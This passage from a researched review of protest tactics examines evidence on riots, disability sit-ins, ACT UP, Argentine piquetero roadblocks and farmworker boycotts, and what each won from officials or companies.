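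Fording (1997), in *The Conditional Effect of Violence as a Political Tactic*, found that unrest expanded welfare in states where black residents had real access to the vote. This fits Piven and Cloward's view that disorder works best on leaders worried about elections. In *The Political Response to Black Insurgency*, Fording (2001) found that states also responded to unrest by imprisoning more people.

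On balance, the evidence suggests that riots had some effect on the welfare rolls, mostly through the federal government and in states where black people could vote. The studies provide much less evidence about the NWRO, because they measured riots rather than mothers' sit-ins at welfare offices. They also leave out the harm the riots did to the poor at the next election.

### Protest and the white vote

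In *Agenda Seeding*, Wasow (2020) studied black-led protests between 1960 and 1972. Nonviolent protests, especially those that police or white mobs attacked, drew attention to civil rights, and the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points in nearby counties. When protesters started the violence, newspapers and politicians talked more about crime and disorder.

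Places that had riots may have differed from other places in other ways, so Wasow used the weather to isolate the effect of the riots. After King's assassination on April 4, 1968, violence broke out in more than a hundred cities, but less often where it rained. If rain that week had no other connection to the November election, any difference in how wet and dry places voted should come from the violence. Wasow estimated that the violence moved between 1.5 and 7.9 percent of white voters toward the Republicans. Nixon won the popular vote by less than one percentage point, and Wasow concludes that the riots probably decided the election.

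The range is wide, and the method is open to doubt. *Rain, Rain, Go Away* (Mellon 2021) lists nearly 200 other things that researchers have linked to the weather, any of which could undermine a study like this. Neighboring counties also tend to share rain and politics, so the study has fewer independent comparisons than counties.

Riots do not always push voters to the right. *Can Violent Protest Change Local Policy Support?* (Enos, Kaufman and Sands, 2019) compared votes on school funding before and after the 1992 Los Angeles riot. Support for spending on public schools rose among both black and white voters who lived near the violence. Both studies could be right, because Los Angeles voters in 1992 were more liberal than the country that elected Nixon, and they were voting on schools, not for a president.

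### Do people turn against disruptive protesters?

Most protests by people without jobs fall somewhere between a peaceful march and a riot. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments on such tactics, with about 3,400 participants. People read about or watched protests for causes such as animal rights and racial justice. Some saw a moderate protest, while others saw activists block traffic, damage property or use other extreme tactics. The extreme tactics made people see the protesters as less moral, identify with them less and support their movement less. The dilemma is that these tactics are often the best way to get into the news.

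A movement with more than one organization may escape some of this damage. *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) found that people liked a moderate group more when another group in the same movement used radical tactics. The moderate group looked more reasonable by comparison.

Ostarek and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. They surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway for several days in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. The change was small, and the study had no comparison group that the news could not reach.

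Public sympathy also doesn't reliably predict whether a target will concede. In a 1961 Gallup poll, 57 percent of Americans said that sit-ins, freedom rides and similar protests would hurt black people's chances of integration in the South. Yet the lunch-counter sit-ins that Biggs and Andrews studied cost shop owners money whether or not the public approved, and they made desegregation much more likely.

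## Disability and AIDS protests, 1977–1990

Disabled Americans had plenty of public sympathy in 1977, but the government was still not enforcing a civil rights law Congress had passed for them four years earlier. That April, more than a hundred disabled people and their supporters occupied a federal office in San Francisco for almost a month, and the government put the law into effect. A decade later, people with AIDS, whom many Americans feared, pressed the government for experimental drugs.

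### A law that needed one signature

Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 barred any program that received federal money from discriminating against disabled people. No mass movement had demanded it. *Lomax's Matrix* (Schweik, 2011) reports that congressional staff quietly inserted the clause, using language from the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Section 504 had little effect until the Department of Health, Education and Welfare (HEW) issued regulations defining discrimination, which other agencies would copy. Without regulations, judges reached contradictory decisions. In *Short History of the 504 Sit-in*, the sit-in organizer Kitty Cone recalls a ruling that a bus driver who stopped and opened the doors had not discriminated against a wheelchair user.

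Hospitals, universities and local governments opposed the regulations, which would apply to them, and HEW delayed. Disabled people sued, and in *Cherry v. Mathews* (1976) the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that HEW had to issue regulations, but it set no deadline. Jimmy Carter promised action during his presidential campaign that year. After he took office, HEW set up a task force with no disabled representatives to study the finished draft, and the list of possible changes grew to about twenty. One change would have let neighboring universities share the duty of offering accessible courses, so a disabled student might have had to attend several campuses to get a full education.

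The American Coalition of Citizens with Disabilities (ACCD), a national alliance of disability groups, learned of the changes through leaks. It demanded that the HEW secretary, Joseph Califano, sign the regulations unchanged by April 4, 1977, and threatened sit-ins if he refused. Cone thought this was brilliant, because waiting for HEW to publish weaker regulations would have forced the protesters to fight each change separately. The demand also made it hard for Califano to offer a token concession, since anyone could compare the text he signed with the draft.

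### Twenty-six days in San Francisco

On April 5, protesters gathered at HEW offices in ten cities. In Washington, about fifty got into the waiting room outside Califano's office. Guards ripped out the phones, kept out food and at first stopped one man from getting his heart medication, according to *Disability Protest*, part of an official history of the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990. Frank Bowe, the ACCD's director, said in *The 25 Day Siege That Brought Us 504* (Ervin, 1986) that he had warned the press that lives were in danger, but reporters could not confirm it and nothing came of the story. The protesters left after 28 hours, and most of the other sit-ins lasted a day or less.

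HEW tried the same methods in San Francisco. The Longmore Institute's *Virtual Tour*, a day-by-day account, records that officials turned off the hot water, restricted the phones and refused to let anyone who left return. But the organizers there had spent a month recruiting supporters. Delancey Street, a rehabilitation program for former prisoners and drug users, brought breakfast, and the Black Panthers brought hot dinners. A gay street patrol called the Butterfly Brigade smuggled in walkie-talkies. Congressman Phillip Burton pressed HEW for more phone lines, and Mayor George Moscone got the White House's permission to install showers.

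Corbett O'Toole, who stayed throughout, believed the sit-in would have collapsed without the Panthers' food. Schweik traces the Panthers' help to Brad Lomax, a member with multiple sclerosis who joined the occupation. Two years earlier, Lomax had worked with disability activists in Berkeley to open a service center in East Oakland.

On April 15, Burton and another congressman held a hearing on the occupied floor. Cone recalls that HEW's representative walked out and locked himself in an office, and that Burton kicked the door and told him to come out. *Confronting the D.C. Power* (Williams, 1977), written that summer, reports that some protesters feared regional officials would let them sit there forever while Califano weakened the regulations. The protesters sent eighteen people and seven attendants to Washington. The machinists' union helped pay for the trip and rented a truck with a lift,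 because the city had no accessible transport.

The delegates held a vigil outside Califano's house and picketed Carter's church. They also met Senator Alan Cranston, who had supported the administration's position. He raised the administration's objections one by one, a different delegate answered each, and he changed his mind in front of television cameras. Cranston and 28 colleagues then wrote or signed letters of support. Califano signed the regulations on April 28. Lawyers confirmed that day that the regulations had not been changed, although Cone calls them "almost unchanged".

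### Why signing was cheaper than refusing

Under the decision rule, Califano had little to lose by conceding. The regulations were ready, Congress did not have to vote, and other institutions would bear most of the expense over many years. He would have had to sign something eventually to satisfy a court ruling and a campaign promise, so by conceding he gave up only the changes that hospitals and universities wanted.

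Using force could have harmed Califano much more. Cone told Ervin that the protesters had at first expected HEW to arrest them, but that it decided not to because they had so much popular support in California. Williams reports in *Gazing into The Eye of Power* that Califano, speaking at a bookshop in 2004, recalled fearing the headline "Dog Bites Cripple". New York officials had been similarly reluctant to use force against the League of the Physically Handicapped in 1935. HEW still ended the Washington sit-in without arrests by keeping out food. In San Francisco it had to choose between carrying people out and letting their allies feed them.

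*Disability Protest* concludes that Califano would eventually have had to sign the regulations, but that the protests made it extremely difficult for him to weaken them. If so, the protesters won stronger regulations and perhaps an earlier signing. It is less clear which protests mattered most. Bowe doubted that the California delegation had any direct effect and thought that the vigil at Califano's home had made him angrier. In 2004, Califano signed a book for Williams and thanked him for giving HEW "the energy" to issue the regulations, but he may simply have been polite. Cranston's change of position is better evidence, because it was public and came only a week before the signing.

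### ADAPT and the buses

Winning strong HEW regulations did not give wheelchair users access to buses. The Department of Transportation wrote its own Section 504 rules, which would have phased in accessible public transport. The transit agencies' trade association fought the rules and a federal court overturned them, so disabled people had to take on one transit agency at a time. Nineteen disabled people had already blocked buses in Denver overnight in July 1978, a protest that led to the founding of American Disabled for Accessible Public Transit (ADAPT). Its members stopped buses in other cities by parking their wheelchairs around them.

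Conceding was much more expensive for a transit agency than for Califano. If a lift added $10,000 to the price of a bus, equipping 500 buses would cost $5 million, plus repairs, while a blockade delayed a few routes for an afternoon. Agencies preferred to offer separate minibuses that disabled passengers had to book by phone.

ADAPT was protesting in Chicago by 1984, but the city's transit authority refused to give in. In 1988 a judge ruled that the authority's telephone booking service was not an adequate substitute for accessible buses. Later that year its board voted to put lifts on more than 500 new buses, according to the Chicago History Museum. The legal complaint seems to have been decisive, as the title of Francis's *There Weren’t Always Wheelchair Lifts on Chicago Buses* suggests, because it made refusal illegal as well as unpopular. ADAPT's protests kept the issue in the news during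 the years the case took.

### How the Americans with Disabilities Act passed

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990 extended the ban on discrimination to most private employers and to businesses such as shops and restaurants, whether or not they received federal money. It also required lifts or ramps on new city buses. The bill began inside the government. According to the official history, *Equality of Opportunity* (Young 1997), Congress asked a small federal agency, the National Council on the Handicapped, to review disability programs. In 1986 the council recommended a broad civil rights law, which it later drafted. A Republican senator and a Democratic congressman introduced the bill in April 1988.

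The bill's most valuable supporter was George H. W. Bush. As vice president, he had led a deregulation task force that considered weakening the Section 504 regulations. Disabled people sent thousands of letters, and Evan Kemp, a disabled lawyer, lobbied Bush's counsel. The task force dropped the idea in 1983. Bush supported disability rights in his 1988 presidential campaign, and his administration negotiated a compromise bill with the Senate, which passed it 76 to 8 in September 1989. *Fashioning a Durable ADA*, another chapter of the official history, says Bush's endorsement "essentially guaranteed" that some version would pass. Nearly half the House had already cosponsored the bill.

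Business groups had been too late to change much of the bill in the Senate. In the House, they wanted to "slow it down long enough for education", as a small-business lobbyist put it in *Lobbying & Grass Roots Activities*. The bill had to go through four committees, which gave them time to argue for weaker provisions.

On March 12, 1990, about 475 people marched from the White House to the Capitol to protest the delay in passing the Americans with Disabilities Act. About three dozen ADAPT members then left their wheelchairs and crawled up the 83 marble steps, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation. Police arrested 104 people at a further protest inside the building and took about two hours to wheel them out, according to the news report *Disabled Protest and Are Arrested*. The House passed the bill in May, and Bush signed it on July 26.

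The Capitol Crawl cannot explain the president's support or the Senate vote, because both came first. The day after the crawl, the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *Disabled Persons Rally, Crawl Up Capitol Steps* (1990) that the House logjam was already expected to break soon. The crawl may have hurried the committees or discouraged members from weakening the bill, but nobody has measured either effect. The San Francisco sit-in probably contributed more. According to Young, the ADA avoided much of the debate that a completely new law would have faced because it built on legal principles that the Section 504 regulations had already tested. If Califano had signed weaker regulations in 1977, the bill's supporters would have had a worse model.

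Before the final vote, the House added an amendment that would have let employers move workers with AIDS out of food-handling jobs, although the disease does not spread through food. Disability groups rejected the amendment rather than abandon people with AIDS, and Congress left it out of the final law.

### ACT UP and experimental drugs

People with AIDS also protested on their own behalf. The AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power (ACT UP) began in New York in 1987, when AIDS was killing most people who developed it. AZT was the only federally approved drug to treat the disease. WETA's *In 1988, ACT UP Demonstrators Occupied the FDA Headquarters* (2025) explains that ACT UP's main goal was "getting drugs into bodies". The group therefore targeted the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decided when patients could have new drugs.

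On October 11, 1988, about 1,500 activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland, according to the ACT UP Oral History Project's *Seize Control of the FDA*. They blocked doors and roads, but police kept them out of the building. They wanted faster drug approvals, an end to trials that gave some patients a placebo, and access to drugs that had passed the first round of safety tests.

Ten days later, the FDA published rules for approving drugs for life-threatening diseases more quickly. It could hardly have written them in that time. Bush's deregulation task force had asked for faster procedures that summer, and drug companies wanted them too. The concession was easier to grant because ACT UP was asking a regulator for something a conservative administration already favored.

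ACT UP's influence is clearer in research policy. *A National AIDS Treatment Research Agenda*, which ACT UP presented at a conference in Montreal in June 1989, pointed out that half of people with AIDS could not tolerate AZT. Most trials of similar drugs tested AZT or compared a new drug with it, so they excluded these patients. The agenda proposed that trials add a separate group in which these patients would all receive the new drug instead of being randomly assigned to a treatment.

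It also called for a "parallel track" to let people who could not join a drug's trial get the drug while the trial continued. Anthony Fauci, who headed the federal institute responsible for much AIDS research, had opposed the idea but changed his mind that month. The drug ddI soon went to 5,000 people outside the normal approval process, according to POZ's *All in Good Time*.

Researchers had practical reasons to listen to people with AIDS. A trial needs patients who enroll and follow instructions, but people desperate for treatment sometimes shared their pills, secretly took other drugs or had their pills tested to find out whether they were placebos. If enough patients did this, the trial produced no clear answer. Researchers therefore depended on patients' cooperation, much as the lawyers in Piven's example depended on their nannies, and this gave people with AIDS leverage that the unemployed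 lacked.

ACT UP members taught themselves enough immunology and statistics to argue with scientists, and some joined official committees. POZ, a sympathetic source, credits them with redesigning trial procedures that the FDA adopted. The experts who joined committees kept some of their power, partly because other members were still protesting outside and partly because officials needed their knowledge. Piven and Cloward would expect such activists to lose their power, as they thought the leaders of the Workers Alliance had. But having some members on committees while others protested caused resentment within ACT UP, and in 1992 some of the experts left to found the Treatment Action Group.

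Faster access to drugs did not always help patients. In 1993 a large European trial found that starting AZT before symptoms appeared brought no lasting benefit. Drug combinations that controlled the virus did not arrive until the mid-1990s.

### The price of AZT

ACT UP also protested against Burroughs Wellcome, which made AZT. In April 1989, four members used steel plates to seal themselves inside one of its offices, according to Peace News' *Case study*. On September 14, seven members chained themselves to a balcony at the New York Stock Exchange. Within days, the company cut AZT's price by 20 percent, from about $8,000 to $6,400 a year for a typical patient, and said it had planned to do so anyway.

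The maker of AZT might have cut its price even without protests, because it had good reason to expect many more customers. *Manufacturer Reduces Price of AZT by 20%*, in the *Los Angeles Times*, reported that new research had shown the drug to work at lower doses and in people at earlier stages of infection. The number of potential patients was about to grow from 50,000 to 600,000. If all 50,000 had paid $8,000 a year, sales would have been $400 million. At the lowest dose and new price, the drug would cost about $2,200 a year wholesale, and 600,000 patients would bring in $1.3 billion. The protests were not the only cause of the price cut, though they made a high price more embarrassing and may have affected the date or size of the cut.

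### How often did disability protests win?

These campaigns are famous largely because they won something, so they do not show how often disabled protesters succeed. In *Characteristics of disability protests around the world 1969*, Barnartt (2003) analyzed more than 1,100 protests, which she found mainly through newspaper reports. In *Disability Protests*, which covers the United States from 1970 to 1999, she and Richard Scotch found that protests became more varied over time but drew less public attention.

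In 1988, students at Gallaudet University in Washington, which serves deaf people, closed the campus for a week after its trustees chose a hearing president. The trustees then appointed a deaf president instead. The students had an advantage that most disabled protesters lack, because their university could not function without them.

It is difficult to calculate a success rate from such a collection. On April 5, 1977, protesters in ten cities made the same demand, and Califano granted it. An analyst could record ten successes, or one success and nine failures because only one occupation lasted. Newspapers also leave out many small protests that achieve nothing, which would make the rate too high. Even an accurate rate would not show how many targets would have given way without a protest. Estimating that would require a comparison like the one Biggs and Andrews made for the lunch-counter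 sit-ins.

### Rights without many more jobs

The rules that disabled protesters won have been hard to enforce. Cone writes that the government never enforced Section 504 as it should have. Much of the ADA's enforcement depends on individuals, who have to complain or sue. In 1999 the Supreme Court narrowed the definition of disability so far that many of them lost, and Congress did not broaden it again until 2008. In spring 2026, the Justice Department gave public bodies another year to make their online services accessible, as Dhenin (2026) reports in *The Justice Department Just Shut Disabled People Out of Essential Online Services*.

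Employment has improved even less than access. In 2024, fewer than two in five disabled Americans of working age had a job, compared with about three in four of those without a disability. Some economists found that disabled people's employment fell in the years after the ADA, possibly because employers worried about the cost of adapting workplaces or about being sued by someone they dismissed. Others blame changes in disability benefits or in who described themselves as disabled. The law did not produce the large increase in jobs that many supporters had hoped for. It protects employees better than job applicants, because applicants seldom learn why they were rejected.

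### Families, sympathy and Medicaid

Disability affects families of every class and party, and several of the ADA's sponsors had personal experience of it. Congressman Tony Coelho had epilepsy, Senator Tom Harkin's brother was deaf, and Senator Lowell Weicker's son had Down syndrome. *Allyship Changes in American Disability Protests over Five Decades* (Barnartt, 2020) found that parents were the most common individual allies at disability protests and that veterans' groups were the most common allies from outside the movement. Parents and veterans' groups both have influence with conservatives whom other protesters struggle to reach.

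ACT UP won concessions without this kind of sympathy. Most Americans with AIDS were gay men or people who injected drugs, and many politicians shunned them. But ACT UP had educated members with professional skills and media contacts, and it won where officials or companies had their own reasons to agree. Sympathy probably matters most when a concession is expensive and nobody powerful wants it.

Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, is a harder test of what protest can win. It pays for the attendants who allow many disabled people to live at home, and ADAPT made this funding its main cause after 1990. In 2017, police carried ADAPT members away from the Senate majority leader's office as they protested a Republican bill that would have cut Medicaid deeply. The bill failed by one vote, but hospitals, doctors and several Republican governors had also opposed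 it. Police arrested disabled protesters again in 2025, but Congress passed the cuts that year after the vice president broke a tie in the Senate. *Not Better Off* (Vincent, 2026) cites an official estimate that federal spending on Medicaid and a related children's program will fall by about $1 trillion over ten years. The law also added strict new work requirements (Here and Now, 2026).

The ADA passed easily, in part because it required little new federal spending. Home care needs money every year, so disabled people have to defend it in each budget, and sympathetic politicians may still prefer a tax cut. Even the right to live at home has become less secure. In 1999 the Supreme Court ruled that keeping disabled people in institutions without good reason was discrimination under the ADA. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that states do not have to provide the services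 that help people stay at home (Armour, *People With Disabilities Fear Service Cuts as Trump's DOJ Questions Legal Protections*, 2026). Seven states were already backing a lawsuit against related protections (Dhenin, *Disability Rights Are at Risk as 7 States Back Case*, 2026).

An opinion, like Califano's regulations, does not need a vote in Congress. It helped the protesters of 1977 that one official could grant their demand with a signature, but later officials can weaken such a concession just as easily. In November 2026, hundreds of disabled people and caregivers asked lawmakers at the Indiana Statehouse to protect Medicaid home services, according to Hoosier Politics Now's *Disability Advocates Take Their Fight to Indiana Statehouse* (2026).

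## Roadblocks by the unemployed in Argentina, 1996–2026

From 1996, laid-off workers in Argentina blocked highways with crowds and burning tires. They called themselves *piqueteros*, after the picket lines that strikers set up at factory gates. They could not stop production, because their employers had dismissed them, but they could stop the trucks that other people's work depended on. This did more damage to the wider economy than disabled protesters could do by occupying an office, though an occupation could embarrass an official.

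### The oil towns

*In the Shadow of the Neoliberal Reforms* (Torre, 2016) traces the movement to remote towns built around YPF, the state oil company. The government privatized YPF in 1992, and huge layoffs followed. Former employees set up small firms to supply the new owners, but most of these firms were bankrupt within four years.

In June 1996 the governor of Neuquén province suspended plans for a fertilizer plant that two of these towns, Cutral-Có and Plaza Huincul, had been counting on. Residents blocked the national highway for seven days, and as many as 20,000 people took part. Shopkeepers, teachers and local politicians joined in because the layoffs were ruining them too. The governor came to the roadblock and promised to defer shopkeepers' debts and give aid to the poor. In the short term, only the shopkeepers got what he had promised them.

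The unemployed went back to the highway ten months later. One person died when the security forces moved in, and about 10,000 people then drove them back. This time the unemployed got 1,500 places in Plan Trabajar ("Work Plan"), a new federal program that paid people for temporary public work. In May 1997, after another week-long blockade, people in two oil towns in the northern province of Salta won about 5,000 temporary benefits and 1,400 permanent jobs in private oil companies.

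These towns resembled the mining villages where Richards found Britain's unemployed easiest to organize, because everyone knew each other and had lost out at the same time. Conceding also cost a governor little, since the federal government and international lenders paid for the program. Organizers elsewhere noticed, and Torre quotes one in greater Buenos Aires who recalled telling a mayor, "You give us Trabajar subsidies or we will block the road". The mayor gave them the subsidies.

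### The move to greater Buenos Aires

A third of the country's people lived in the suburbs around the capital, but the unemployed there had lost different jobs at different times and had no single employer to blame. Experienced organizers made up for this. In La Matanza, a district of 1.3 million people, a Catholic teacher named Luis D'Elía and a former factory worker named Juan Carlos Alderete had both led occupations of vacant land in the 1980s. Their neighborhood groups grew into the two largest piquetero organizations.

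They started small. In July 1997 Alderete's group blocked traffic and occupied a square until officials promised 70 workfare places, then had to occupy city hall to make them keep the promise. When President Fernando de la Rúa cut Plan Trabajar to 50,000 places in 2000, the two organizations blocked National Route 3, the main road south from the capital, for six days. The government restored the places but was slow to deliver them, so the organizations blocked the road again that November and for sixteen days the following May.

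During the November blockade, the government put off negotiating until the truck drivers' union and other unions threatened a general strike. The unemployed therefore relied partly on the leverage of people who still had jobs. Garay (2019) argues that such alliances have received too little attention and that they helped the movement gain national influence. Because the blockade combined disruption with union support, it does not show whether disruption works without third-party support.

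Repression usually backfired in these years. In May 2000 police and protesters clashed in General Mosconi, one of the Salta oil towns. De la Rúa blamed the violence on a badly handled privatization and the political use of Plan Trabajar, according to *Protest of Jobs Program Turns Violent in Argentina* in the *Los Angeles Times*. Two people died in another confrontation there in June 2001, and piqueteros across the country protested. After a national assembly that July, the organizations held a day of protest that brought 40,000 to 50,000 people to about 145 simultaneous blockades, according to *Popular Mobilization and Geographic Distributive Paths* (Lodola, 2003).

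### Block, negotiate, distribute

The roadblocks settled into a routine:

1. An organization blocked a road and named its price, usually a number of workfare places.
2. Officials came to negotiate, and the organization reopened the road in return for a quota of places.
3. The organization decided which of its members would get them.
4. If the places did not arrive or the contracts ran out, it blocked the road again.

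Activists took attendance at every roadblock and march. The people who had come most often went to the top of the list, with exceptions for extreme need and a few excused absences. Torre, drawing on work by Ignacio Franceschelli and Lucas Ronconi, explains that this largely solved the free-rider problem. A place paid $150 to $250 a month for up to six months. Suppose a place was worth a total of $1,200, and twenty days at roadblocks raised someone's chance of getting one by 50 percentage points. Each day would then be worth $30, whereas the marcher in the earlier example could expect to gain only 50 cents for his own family.

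De la Rúa's government accidentally strengthened the piquetero organizations. It wanted to take control of workfare away from local bosses of the opposition Peronist party, who used it to reward supporters, so it let nongovernmental organizations apply for places directly. The piqueteros promptly registered as nongovernmental organizations. Recipients had to work four hours a day, and many now did so in the organizations' bakeries, soup kitchens and vegetable gardens. *Social policy and collective action* (Garay, 2007) argues that the workfare program itself gave scattered unemployed people common interests and helped them organize.

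The lists also gave leaders power over very poor people. Members who stopped marching could lose the chance of an income, and the organizations collected small sums from members who received one. Leaders defended the system by saying that a neighborhood that brought a hundred people deserved more than one that brought ten. One told a researcher, "He who wants fish must get wet". Torre thinks the system taught members to credit their own efforts instead of a politician's favor. That may be right, but members still depended on leaders who could remove them from the list.

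Peronist brokers could be worse. *The Distributive Politics of Emergency Employment Programs in Argentina (1993-2002)* (Giraudy 2007) cites reports that brokers in some suburbs kept a third of each payment. The Argentine policy institute CIPPEC (2017) analyzed 4,891 complaints of political favoritism in two workfare programs between 2002 and 2007. Complaints are a poor measure of how common the abuse was, because some may have been unfounded and people who feared losing their benefit had good reason not to complain.

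### The 2001 crisis and the program for heads of household

Plan Trabajar was never large. It had a monthly average of 62,000 recipients in 1996, 126,000 in 1997 and 105,000 in 1999. It reached between 8 and about 20 percent of the unemployed, depending on the estimate.

In December 2001 the economy collapsed. The government limited cash withdrawals to stop a run on the banks, which left the informal economy short of cash, and food aid and workfare payments stopped. Crowds looted nearly 300 shops, eighteen people died, and De la Rúa resigned. Eduardo Duhalde, the Peronist who took over in January, created a program for unemployed heads of household that paid 150 pesos a month, by then worth about $50. Ronconi's *Estimates of the Benefit Incidence of Workfare* reports that the number of people on workfare rose from 100,000 to two million, in a country of 39 million, and that only 55 percent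 of participants came from the poorest fifth of the population.

Protest had made it dangerous for a government to ignore the unemployed, but the economic collapse would have pushed any government toward emergency aid. On June 26, 2002, police killed two piqueteros during a blockade of a bridge into Buenos Aires. Press photographs contradicted the official account, and within a week the scandal led President Duhalde to announce an early presidential election.

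### Did roadblocks or need decide where the places went?

Lodola compared Argentina's 24 provinces to test whether unemployment or roadblocks predicted how much Plan Trabajar money each received in a given year. From 1996 to 1999, provinces with higher unemployment received more. In 1997, for example, a province with an unemployment rate one percentage point higher received about $960,000 more, and roadblocks made no clear difference. In 2000 and 2001, roadblocks predicted the money and unemployment no longer did.

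| Extra money for a province with one more roadblock | 2000 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| All 24 provinces | $63,000 | $40,000 |
| Without Buenos Aires province | $2,000 | $6,000 |

At $1,200 a place, $40,000 would pay for about 33 people. But the figures in the second row are too imprecise to distinguish from zero, so the result depends on one province. Buenos Aires had about 47 percent of the country's unemployed but originally received only 7.5 percent of the money, partly because it had a large social fund of its own. The government may have given in to the blockades of Route 3, or it may have been correcting this old imbalance while the blockades happened to be growing. Lodola also writes that protest explained 41.9 percent of the variation in 2000 and 82.6 percent in 2001, but those numbers are standardized coefficients, which do not measure shares of variation.

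Giraudy measured the percentage of people in each province who were on federal employment programs from 1993 to 2002. She found that it was related to roadblocks, unemployment, party ties and having more seats in Congress than the province's population justified. Her estimates imply that in a province of a million people, each additional roadblock came with 12 to 19 more places in the programs. Each day of a blockade is a separate roadblock in her data, so a six-day blockade would come with roughly 70 to 115 more places.

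These effects are small compared with the jump in 2002, when coverage rose by more than three percent of the population everywhere. Under Giraudy's method, that jump is attributed to the economic crisis. As with the American riots of the 1960s, comparing places would miss any effect the roadblocks had on the whole country.

Weitz-Shapiro (2006), in *Partisanship and Protest*, measured the distribution of the money differently and also found that the effect of protest changed over time. She found the usual signs of party favoritism under only one of the two administrations she studied.

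Causation could also run the other way. Moscovich (2012) found that federal spending increased the number of protests in the provinces, especially where the money bypassed provincial governments. If people conclude from a grant that roadblocks work, provinces with more program places will have more roadblocks even if the first places had nothing to do with protest. Accounts of individual blockades are more convincing evidence that protests won places, because officials at La Matanza and in the oil towns agreed to specific numbers of places in return for the reopening of specific roads.

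### From the road to the ministry

Blockades mattered less after Néstor Kirchner became president in 2003. Perez, in *Institutional Strengthening in a Receding Movement*, attributes the piqueteros' loss of influence to the economic recovery, a government that appealed to part of the movement, changing public opinion and quarrels between organizations. Some leaders took government posts, while others held back because their members liked Kirchner.

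The organizations survived by helping to run social programs. *Buying stones*, a study of 364 national programs between 2008 and 2019, concludes that discretionary spending reduced protest and that the movements themselves managed the level of conflict. This is compatible with Moscovich's finding, since money can encourage outsiders to start blocking roads while giving established organizations a reason to stop.

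Some gains no longer depended on the organizations. In December 2001, a union federation and its allies held an unofficial ballot in which more than three million people voted for unemployment insurance, a child allowance and a universal pension. Garay notes that later governments adopted central parts of these proposals. From 2009, the state paid a child allowance to unemployed and informal workers, whether or not they had joined the marches.

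### The counter-strategy since December 2023

Javier Milei won the presidency in November 2023 after promising to end the roadblocks. His government acted against every step of the old bargain within weeks of taking office.

In a protocol, the security ministry instructed federal forces to clear any blocked road without waiting for a judge's order. In 2001 the largest organizations had proposed leaving a lane open to give the government less excuse to use force, but the protocol also covered partial blockades, so an open lane no longer protected them. Police were to identify participants and vehicles, and the government said it would bill the organizers for the cost of policing.

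The minister responsible for welfare then announced that anyone who blocked a street would lose their benefits. She also ended the organizations' role in certifying that recipients had done their work. Most recipients already got the money in their own bank accounts, so direct payment mainly removed the organizations' say over who stayed on the program. A telephone line took anonymous complaints from people who said leaders had forced them to march. Prosecutors later charged leaders of one organization, Polo Obrero, who denied the charges.

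These measures brought back the free-rider problem, because people now risked losing an income if they came, whereas under the attendance lists they had risked losing it if they stayed home. Their organization had nothing to offer them for taking that risk.

In 2024 the government split the main workfare program, which had more than a million recipients, into two. One, Volver al Trabajo ("Return to Work"), was for people it thought could find jobs. The government froze the monthly payment at 78,000 pesos in a year when prices more than doubled, but it also doubled the child allowance, which goes straight to families. Poor households with children therefore kept some protection, while the money that had sustained the organizations shrank.

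Roadblocks became much rarer. The protocol, the threat to benefits, the prosecutions and the loss of the lists came at about the same time, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Milei also had a recent mandate for repression, which De la Rúa and Duhalde had lacked. In March 2025 a tear-gas canister seriously injured a photographer at a march supporting pensioners. The government kept the protocol, and Milei's party won the midterm elections that October.

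Protest has continued in a weaker form. In July 2026 security forces used the anti-roadblock protocol to clear Rosario's ring road, where protesters were demanding better pensions and wages and the continuation of Volver al Trabajo (El Ciudadano, *Rosario*, 2026). Thirty years after Cutral-Có, they were defending a program whose value inflation had already greatly reduced. In August the government fenced off the center of Buenos Aires before unions and social movements marched over household debt (La Nación, *El Gobierno blindó la Plaza de Mayo y aplicará el protocolo antipiquetes*, 2026). In September two left-wing leaders filed for habeas corpus before a march, seeking to prevent arbitrary arrests (La Nación, *La izquierda presentó un habeas corpus para “evitar detenciones arbitrarias”*, 2026).

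### The French occupations of 1997–98

While the piqueteros were spreading to Buenos Aires, unemployed people in France were occupying benefit offices. The unemployment insurance system had abolished local funds that helped claimants in emergencies. In December 1997, associations of the unemployed and the CGT union federation took over dozens of the system's offices and demanded a Christmas bonus of 3,000 francs and higher minimum benefits. Polls showed that most of the public supported them, which was awkward for Lionel Jospin, the Socialist prime minister, who had won an election that June.

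On January 9, 1998, Jospin announced an emergency fund of one billion francs, and police began clearing the offices the next day. The fund came to about 330 francs ($55) for each of France's three million unemployed. Local officials decided who got help, so the associations could not hand out places or use a list to keep people coming, and the movement soon faded. But at the end of that year the government paid a Christmas bonus to people on the lowest benefits, and later governments kept paying one for more than 25 years.

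## Consumer boycotts of companies, 1965–2026

A consumer boycott puts pressure directly on a company, whereas Argentina's roadblocks pressured the government mostly by hurting bystanders. It is also safer, since police rarely arrest people for refusing to buy a product. Montgomery's bus riders could boycott effectively because they paid most of the fares. California's grape pickers bought too few grapes to hurt the growers, so they persuaded shoppers thousands of miles away to stop buying them.

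### How grape pickers turned to shoppers

In September 1965, Filipino farmworkers around Delano, California, struck for $1.40 an hour. A mostly Mexican American union led by Cesar Chavez and Dolores Huerta soon joined them. The growers hired replacements and brought in the harvest. Federal labor law excluded farmworkers, so the growers did not have to bargain with their unions.

The exclusion also helped farmworkers. Since 1947, federal law had limited how unions could pressure a neutral business, such as a shop, to stop handling an employer's goods. These limits did not cover farmworkers, so they could picket supermarkets and ask them to stop selling the grapes.

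The union first boycotted Schenley, a liquor company that owned vineyards near Delano. Schenley earned far more from its well-known whiskeys than from grapes, and it recognized the union in April 1966. Giumarra, the largest grower of table grapes, was harder to hurt because shoppers could not tell its grapes from anyone else's. When the union boycotted Giumarra in 1967, the company shipped grapes under other growers' labels. In early 1968 the union therefore asked people to stop buying any California table grapes, and it sent strikers to distant cities, where churches, students and other unions helped them picket.

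Supermarkets had less reason to resist than growers. Suppose a store made a profit of $200 a week on grapes, and pickets drove away 100 customers who were each worth $5 a week in profit. The store would lose $500 a week by keeping the grapes and $200 by dropping them. The growers had much more at stake, but they could not store their crop for long. The Defense Department helped them by buying more grapes for troops in Vietnam.

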